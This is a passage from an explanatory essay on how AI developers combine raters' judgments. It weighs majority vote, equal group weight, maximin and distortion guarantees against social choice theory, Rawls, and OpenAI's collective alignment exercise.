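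A random draw gives a minority more say than majority rule does, since under majority rule a group that is always outvoted decides nothing. But the draw doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. As in the 70/30 example, a mild preference among most people can outweigh an intense one among the rest, and the result can fall arbitrarily far below the best possible average.

The losses were limited in the four real datasets the researchers tested. Even so, among 2,387 people who had compared chatbot replies, RLHF left some worse off than if the model had chosen at random. Maximising average welfare also left some people worse off than they would have been under random choice. The researchers then maximised the average while guaranteeing each person a minimum level of welfare. This prevented the worst losses but lowered the average, and a higher minimum lowered it further. Raising the minimum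 as far as possible gives the maximin result.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measure the loss for groups with a ratio called distortion. It is the average welfare a group would get from the best fixed mix of replies, divided by the average welfare it gets from the trained model. A distortion of 1 means the group does as well as it would under that mix, and 1.25 means it gets 80% as much welfare.

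Earlier work by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang had found the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee for the whole population when each person makes one comparison. If utilities run from 0 to 1, it is

(*β*/2) × (*e*^*β* + 1) / (*e*^*β* − 1)

In this formula, *β* measures how reliably people choose the reply they like better. The guarantee is 1.08 when *β* is 1 and 2.07 when *β* is 4. More reliable choices make it worse, because someone who always picks the better reply gives no sign of how much better it is. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), an alternative to RLHF, achieves this guarantee for the population but not for groups within it. It looks for a mix of replies that no other mix would beat in head-to-head choices. (It is named after Nash's theory of games and has nothing to do with Nash welfare.)

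Brodkey and colleagues extend the guarantee to every group the developer lists in advance. The groups can overlap, and the model can use a different mix of replies for each combination of group memberships. In one test, 3,369 people had rated four coffees, and the groups included people of certain ages and people with children. In the other, a language model playing various personas had rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The table shows the average distortion for the worst-served group.

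| Method | Coffees | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Separate guarantees for groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| The same method without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every option equally likely, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee task, both methods that trained on the whole population's preferences raised average welfare but left the worst-served group worse off than it would have been with coffees chosen at random. Choosing at random did badly on the second task because two of the six answers were wrong and hardly anyone preferred them.

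These were small tests, and the researchers deliberately included groups whose preferences differed from the population's. The baseline was NLHF, so the results don't show exactly how RLHF would have done. Brodkey and colleagues compare each group's result with the best it could have had from a fixed mix, which the maximin experiments mostly don't do. A group that is hard to please therefore doesn't automatically count as the worst-served. This comparison still needs a common zero for utility, which here comes from the rating scale.

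Much of the improvement comes from giving different groups different replies. A chatbot with user accounts could do this if it knew which groups its users belonged to, but a filter that removes comments from a website can't, because everyone sees the same page.

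## Should minority raters count equally? The arguments on each side

Equal group weight, jury seats and maximin training all let a developer give a small group more influence than its size alone would. Whether the developer should do this depends partly on why it collects raters' judgments.

### What the judgments are for

Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters: extending the developer's judgment, supplying evidence and exercising authority on the public's behalf. Whether minority raters should count equally depends on which role they have.

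Coyne thinks a developer may decide whether its chatbot sounds excited or neutral, because no fact settles the matter and the product belongs to the developer. Raters then apply the developer's preference to more replies. If eight out of ten raters prefer the excited version but the developer wanted the neutral one, the eight have misjudged what the developer wanted, and the developer can overrule them. So neither the majority nor the outvoted raters are entitled to extra weight on questions of tone.

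When raters judge whether a chatbot gave the right dose of a medicine, they supply evidence about a fact, so their weight should depend on what they know. One pharmacist should outweigh nine people who are guessing. Belonging to a social minority matters when it brings knowledge. Coyne cites standpoint epistemology, which holds that people in a particular social position can often foresee harms that outsiders miss. For this purpose, the pool needs enough variety that someone in it knows about each kind of harm, but it needn't match the population.

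Raters' judgments can also help estimate what a community thinks, for example about whether it is offensive to repeat offensive words from popular songs. Tripling the weight of minority raters would bias that estimate, as it would in an opinion poll, unless the pool had too few of them.

Coyne illustrates authority with the question of whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. The result is a fact, but declining to state it raises a question of democratic legitimacy, so Coyne thinks the public should have a say. How much weight minority raters get is then a question of fairness between people. Majority rule is the usual default, though Coyne allows that extra weight for some groups may be justified. But raters have this authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer has agreed, at least implicitly,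 to accept their decisions. Few rating projects clearly meet both conditions, so arguments that treat raters as voters mostly apply by analogy.

One label can mix these roles. A reply marked "harmful" may contain a dangerous dose, a word that offends some readers, or a political opinion. Coyne recommends collecting separate judgments for separate qualities and handling each set differently. A developer could then give minorities extra weight on only some questions.

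### The case for majority vote

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that majority vote is the only rule for choosing between two options that always gives an answer (possibly a tie) and meets three conditions:

- Anonymity: if two voters swap votes, the result stays the same.
- Neutrality: if every voter switches to the other option, the result switches too.
- Positive responsiveness: if an option is tied or ahead and one more voter moves to it, it wins outright.

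Most rules that protect minorities break one of these conditions. Equal group weight isn't anonymous. It gave a target of 1/3 in the ten-rater example, but if one of group B's dissenters swapped labels with someone in group A, the target would fall to 0.24, even though there would still be two "harmful" labels. Removing a reply whenever two out of ten raters object isn't neutral, because it favours removal. Maximin over single raters isn't responsive, because it gives 1/2 whether one rater objects or nine do. The theorem doesn't apply to soft labels, because they record the share of raters who chose each label and leave the decision for later.

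*A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule* (2006) argues that May's conditions are compelling when there are two options. It then extends them to three or more options, where they support choosing the one that the most voters rank first. The economists Dasgupta and Maskin derive majority rule from a different list of conditions, including that voters have no reason to lie.

May's theorem doesn't settle the dispute about minorities, because its anonymity condition assumes that it makes no difference who holds an opinion, and supporters of giving minority raters more weight deny this. Neutrality is also doubtful when one mistake is worse than the other, as when a filter can either leave up a threat or delete a harmless joke. But the theorem does show that anyone who rejects majority vote between two options has to say which condition they are giving up, and why.

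A second argument concerns accuracy. Condorcet's jury theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces to a 1785 essay, assumes that jurors err independently and that each has the same better-than-even chance of being right. Under these assumptions, a majority is more likely to be right than any one juror, and it becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows.

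Independence between raters matters a great deal. Suppose group A makes up 70% of the rater pool and group B makes up 30%. Some replies contain a coded insult that nine out of ten people in group B recognise, but only two out of ten in group A do. A randomly chosen rater has a 41% chance of recognising it. The table compares these replies with ordinary ones, which every rater judges correctly 60% of the time.

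| Number of raters | Majority is right, ordinary replies | Majority is right, coded insults |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 41% |
| 7 | 71% | 31% |
| 101 | 98% | 3% |

Adding raters makes the majority more accurate on ordinary replies but less accurate on coded insults, because most raters tend to miss them. Rawls also declined to base majority rule on Condorcet's theorem, arguing that voters who discuss a question influence one another. Raters rarely confer, but they share instructions and often backgrounds, so their judgments may not be independent either.

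The simplest argument for majority vote is that it treats people as equals. Everyone's judgment counts the same, so outvoted raters can object to the result but can't say they were treated unfairly. This is true even if the majority is wrong.

These arguments are clearest when there are only two replies to compare. With three or more, "majority rule" could mean several different methods. *Social Choice for AI Alignment* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 23 people rank three options and three established voting methods each choose a different winner. Most of the 23 prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A.

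Ordinary RLHF can even overrule a majority. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, describe five people choosing a colour. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. The other two rank red first, then green, then blue. Standard RLHF in effect scores each option by how many comparisons it wins, which gives red 7, blue 6 and green 2. Red wins although three of the five people like blue best, and it would lose to blue if green were not an option. The researchers propose training with NLHF instead, because it approximates a voting rule called a maximal lottery. The lottery always picks an option that beats every other by majority, so this change helps majorities but does nothing for people who are always outvoted.

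### Rawls on voting

The maximin methods borrow Rawls's concern for the worst-off, but he dealt with voting under a separate principle. He counted the right to vote among the equal basic liberties, which take priority over the difference principle. In his view, each vote should have about the same weight, and a society may not give up equal votes in return for higher incomes.

Rawls allows unequal votes only if the people with less influence would accept them because they make their other liberties safer. His example is John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. Mill thought government was like a ship, where passengers let the captain steer because the captain knows more and also wants to arrive safely. Rawls doesn't endorse the proposal, but he says an argument for unequal votes has to take this form.

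Giving the groups equal weight reduces the influence of each rater in group A. To pass Rawls's test, a developer would have to persuade group A's members that their own liberties are safer when group B counts for more. The developer might persuade them in the case of a filter that catches threats against anyone, if group B is better at recognising threats, but seems unlikely to do so for a filter that removes offensive jokes.

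Neither principle, read strictly, covers labels, because equal participation concerns the process that makes binding laws and the difference principle applies only to the basic structure of society. A filter on a very large platform comes closer to what the first principle covers, because it affects what people can say, and freedom of speech is also a basic liberty. If Rawls's theory supports anything here by analogy, it supports equal votes within limits set by rights rather than maximin.

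But he wants equality between citizens, and one vote per rater doesn't achieve that if the pool is 74% White, as in the toxicity dataset that Gordon and colleagues used. One person, one vote is therefore compatible with weighting labels to match the population, and arguably requires it, but it rules out giving every group the same weight regardless of size.

Rawls's defence of majority rule is also modest. He calls it the best available way of reaching just laws, and notes that if a minority could decide, there would be no obvious way to choose which one. But he rejects the idea that whatever the majority wants is right. Citizens who lose a vote normally have to obey the law, but they don't have to agree with it. A developer could similarly let a filter follow the majority while keeping the dissenting labels in the dataset.

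In Rawls's account, people agree to majority rule on the condition that the burden of unjust laws falls roughly evenly on different groups over time. He thinks the duty to comply becomes doubtful for permanent minorities that have suffered injustice for many years.

### Always on the losing side

Suppose two groups disagree about 100 replies, and the members of each group always agree with one another. Group A has 70% of the people and group B has the other 30%. The table shows how many of these disputes each group would win under three rules.

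| Rule | Won by group A | Won by group B | Won by the average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| In proportion to numbers | 70 | 30 | 58 |
| Equal shares, which is also maximin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

If the losing 30% were different people each time, everyone would win about 70 disputes under majority vote, and nobody would have much to complain about. Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to accept when there are many votes and people who lose one may win the next. The average is the same whether the losers change or are always group B. The complaint on behalf of group B is about how the losses are distributed, which a developer can't see from any single label and has to check by looking at who was outvoted across the whole dataset.

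Another argument for giving minority raters extra weight is that some harms fall on only a few people. Suppose the reply in the ten-rater example is a threat against group B. Leaving it up lowers the well-being of each of B's three members by 10 units, and removing it lowers the well-being of each of A's seven members by 1 unit. The total loss is 7 units from removing the reply and 30 from leaving it up. Harsanyi's rule of maximising average well-being would therefore favour removal, so the argument for removal doesn't depend on maximin.

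In this example, removal is better whenever a member of B has more than two and a third times as much at stake as a member of A. Equal group weight gives each member of B two and a third times the weight of a member of A, so it is equivalent to assuming that ratio of stakes. If a group makes up 1% of the pool, the assumed ratio is 99. Members of small groups sometimes have much more at stake, but there is no reason to expect their stakes to rise in exact proportion as the group gets smaller. The argument from harm favours estimating the stakes, which may justify more weight than equal group weight gives, or no extra weight.

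Rawls would object if "stakes" meant strength of feeling. He holds that on questions of justice, legislators should ignore how intensely people want something, including how upset they would be to lose. Harm is different, because someone driven off a website by a threat has lost something regardless of how they feel about it. A developer could therefore ask raters how a reply would affect them as well as how strongly they object to it.

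The third reason for extra weight is that minority raters sometimes know more. In the coded-insult example, weighting the two groups equally would give an average recognition rate of 55%, so with enough raters it would produce the right label where majority vote fails. This works because group B happens to know more about these replies. On a reply in slang that only group A knows, equal weight would give too much influence to people who didn't understand it. Fleisig and colleagues' method of consulting the group that a comment targets matches weight to knowledge more closely, if it identifies the group correctly.

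### What averaging does to a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) show in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* that averaging everyone's preferences can give a minority less than its share, even though it looks like a reasonable compromise in which nobody is simply outvoted. They examined a proposal to program driverless cars using answers from the Moral Machine website. The proposal represents each person's preferences as a list of numbers, one for each feature of an accident, such as the victims' ages, and averages the lists. The car then uses the average list to score the possible outcomes and picks the best one.

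Each list is like an arrow, and only its direction matters for ranking outcomes. In Feffer and colleagues' model there are two groups, everyone in a group has the same arrow, all arrows are equally long, and the cases are equally likely to come from any direction. If the groups' arrows are at an angle *Θ*, the groups disagree about *Θ*/180° of the cases. The average arrow lies between the two, at an angle *φ* from the majority's, and the minority wins a share *φ*/*Θ* of the disputes. If *α* is the minority's share of the population, then

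tan *φ* = *α* sin *Θ* / (1 − *α* + *α* cos *Θ*)

The table shows what this means for minorities of 30% and 10%.

| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Disputes won by a 30% minority | Disputes won by a 10% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% | 9% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% | 7% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% | 5% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% | 2% |

The more the groups disagree, the smaller the share of disputes the minority wins. If each group's preferences are drawn as an arrow, groups that disagree strongly have arrows pointing in nearly opposite directions. Adding the minority's smaller arrow to the majority's then mostly shortens the majority's arrow and hardly turns it, and the arrow's length has no effect on the car's choices.

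The result is worse if people misreport their preferences. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the average match its own true preferences exactly. If a 30% minority's arrow is at a right angle to the majority's, the majority needs to report an arrow turned about 25° from its true direction, away from the minority's. The sideways pull of that report is 0.7 × sin 25.4° = 0.3, which cancels the minority's. The minority can't counter this by changing its own report, because its sideways pull is already as strong as it can be.

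Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever the two groups' fixed reports reach a stable outcome, the majority wins every dispute. If the groups are almost opposed (about 155° apart or more for a 30% minority), no such outcome exists, because one side always has a reason to change its report. They also argue informally that the majority doesn't need to conspire, since each person only has to know the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average.

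Averaging rewards exaggeration by the larger group, whereas maximin rewarded it in the smaller one. Taking the median of each number lets the majority win everything even when everyone is honest, as in the earlier example. Drawing one person at random and following that person's preferences gives the minority its exact share on average and gives no one a reason to lie, but it ignores everyone else. If a chatbot drew a new person for every question, the luck would even out, but a single draw that fixed the behaviour of every driverless car would leave far too much to chance.

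These results apply only loosely to chatbots, because raters compare replies rather than submit lists of numbers. Under the assumptions described earlier, pooled RLHF works more like the random draw. But a developer who trained a reward model for each person and then averaged the models' parameters could face the same problem.

### Objections to extra weight

The most direct objection to equal group weight is that it treats people unequally. A member of a 1% group counts as much as 99 other people. Rawls says that the further such a scheme departs from one person, one vote, the stronger the reasons for it must be. Protecting a group from losing every dispute is a strong reason, but it doesn't require equal shares for groups. A proportional rule would give group B 30 of the 100 disputes while counting everyone the same. So the objection is much stronger against equal group weight as a general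 rule than against proportional results.

Groups are also easy to redraw. There are 511 ways to divide ten raters into two groups, and weighting the groups equally gives different targets for the same ten labels depending on the division.

| How the ten raters are divided | Target |
|---|---|
| Both dissenters in a group of nine, one other rater alone | 0.11 |
| Two groups of five, with one dissenter in each | 0.20 |
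| The original groups of seven and three | 0.33 |
| The two dissenters alone, the other eight together | 0.50 |
| One dissenter alone, the other nine together | 0.56 |

A developer who had seen the labels could make a filter keep or remove this reply by choosing the groups. Rawls discusses a similar problem in elections, where parties redraw districts to suit themselves. He would fix the criteria for drawing districts in advance, without voting statistics, and accept that some arbitrariness will remain and that a random element may be needed. A developer could likewise choose and publish the groups before collecting any labels. That would prevent rigging, but it wouldn't show that the chosen groups are the right ones. Guarantees that cover many overlapping groups at once, like Brodkey and colleagues', make the choice of groups less important.

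A third objection is that an outvoted view may be intolerant. Suppose group B's two dissenters called the reply harmful because it mentions a gay couple without disapproval. Maximin over groups would still set the target to 1/2, because it uses only the labels, not the reasons for them. Majority vote also ignores the reasons, and if most raters are intolerant, their label becomes the target. But maximin can give intolerant raters influence even when few people agree with them.

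Rawls's view of intolerant groups suggests a partial answer. He says an intolerant sect has no right to complain when others don't tolerate it, but others should restrict its freedom only if they have good reason to think their own security or free institutions are in danger. Refusing someone extra weight doesn't restrict their freedom, so a developer could count intolerant raters like anyone else without giving their judgments maximin's extra protection. Someone at the company would still have to decide which judgments are intolerant, which is a moral decision the formula was supposed to avoid.

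Extra weight can also make a few people speak for a whole group. In the ten-rater example, giving the groups equal weight makes half of the result depend on three raters. The studies of demographic groups found that a shared trait is a weak guide to an individual's opinions, so even three careful, honest raters may represent their group badly. Muhumuza and colleagues support recruiting raters from the communities that hateful posts target, but warn against assuming that certain people speak for a community. Recruiting more raters from these communities reduces this problem, and so does asking them for their own opinions instead of their group's.

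The raters whose judgment matters most may also be the ones the material hurts most. Muhumuza and colleagues point out that asking members of marginalised communities to read slurs and threats against themselves causes psychological harm, particularly if the pay is poor. They call for proper pay, voluntary participation, clear warnings and mental-health support. These measures reduce the harm but don't eliminate it. Developers can also collect fewer labels on the worst material, since twenty people don't need to read an undisputed slur, and reserve these raters for cases where their knowledge is likely to change the answer.

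### Alternatives to a single label

Much of the conflict comes from having to give everyone the same answer. Conitzer and colleagues suggest methods that select several answers that reflect the range of voters' opinions. A chatbot could then list them in one reply. It could also vary its answers at random, because any single answer to a controversial question will leave out something relevant. On abortion or taxation, a reply that sets out the main positions may satisfy both the majority and the minority better than either group's favourite would.

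Randomly varying a model's replies is a bad idea when safety is at stake. If a fifth of the population would accept a dangerous reply, a model that matched the population would give that reply a fifth of the time. Listing several answers is also a bad idea when only one is right, as with a medicine's dose, and neither method works for a filter.

Personal settings work when a choice affects only the person who makes it. If group B's members can hide jokes they find cruel, and group A's members can keep them, both groups could get what they want in all 100 disputes from the earlier example. But a threat harms its target even if everyone who reads it has chosen a permissive setting. Also, most people may never change their settings, so somebody still has to choose the default.

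Conitzer and colleagues mention several forms of proportional representation: panels chosen to resemble the population, elected representatives, and letting people delegate their say to someone they trust. As with Sana and colleagues' lottery, a minority with seats can still lose every vote. Group B wins its 30 disputes only if the rule takes earlier results into account when deciding the next one. Group B would gain more, and group A lose less, if B won the disputes that harmed it most.

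A list of rights, by contrast, takes some questions out of the vote. Rawls accepts such limits on majorities if they apply equally to everyone and make people's other liberties more secure. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) proposes a fixed minimum standard for chatbots, which no group's preferences may override. The model should aim at competence and always stay accurate, honest and within the law. It wouldn't help anyone pay a bribe, for instance, even where bribery is normal. Local preferences would decide matters such as language and manners, and genuine trade-offs between values.

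This minimum would stop a group from using extra weight to make a model lie or help with crime. It would settle few disputes between raters, because two people can agree about the facts and the law and still disagree about whether a joke is cruel. A minimum that also protected people from threats or abuse for their religion would settle more, but like any written principle, it would leave open whose judgment it reflects.

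Discussion can change how raters vote. If group B's members explained the coded insult to group A, many of them would probably recognise it next time, and group B would no longer need extra weight on that point. Rawls thinks that discussion usually improves decisions because no one person has all the relevant information or can see all its implications. Feffer and colleagues also recommend debate, arguing that no formula for combining preferences can reconcile people whose values conflict. Debate is too slow for millions of labels, so it is better suited to writing instructions and reviewing disputed cases. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) similarly treats deciding whose interests count as a continuing task for institutions, in which affected communities can contest decisions after the developer has made them.

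### OpenAI's public-input exercise

OpenAI has tried to bring public opinion into its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it asked about 1,000 people to judge replies to prompts on which reasonable people might disagree. The participants lived in 19 countries and came originally from more than 50. About a third lived in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population. Participants had to be able to read English, but they could explain their choices in their own language. OpenAI describes the group as diverse but small, and acknowledges that its entry requirements introduced selection bias.

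Each participant ranked four replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts and gave reasons. OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the larger disagreements involved political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

An average of 80% doesn't show whether any group disagreed much more than the rest. If a tenth of the participants had agreed with the Model Spec only half the time and the others 83% of the time, the average would still have been 80%.

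OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later research, rather than settling them by majority vote, equal group weight or maximin. Researchers and a reasoning model turned the shared preferences into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or practicality. The reviewers also considered risks that participants hadn't been asked about, such as large-scale political manipulation. OpenAI didn't check with the participants that the final proposals matched what they meant.

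In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence about public opinion and OpenAI kept the authority. This division is defensible, especially with an unrepresentative sample, and OpenAI is open about the exercise's limited legitimacy. But because the exercise focuses on shared preferences, a minority with distinctive views is unlikely to change anything, even if nobody outvotes it. OpenAI says on a later page, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, that it is still investing in collective alignment to gather public feedback. The 2025 report suggests that future work could produce several sets of defaults reflecting different values. This would give outvoted participants an alternative to the majority's default without giving anyone's judgment extra weight.
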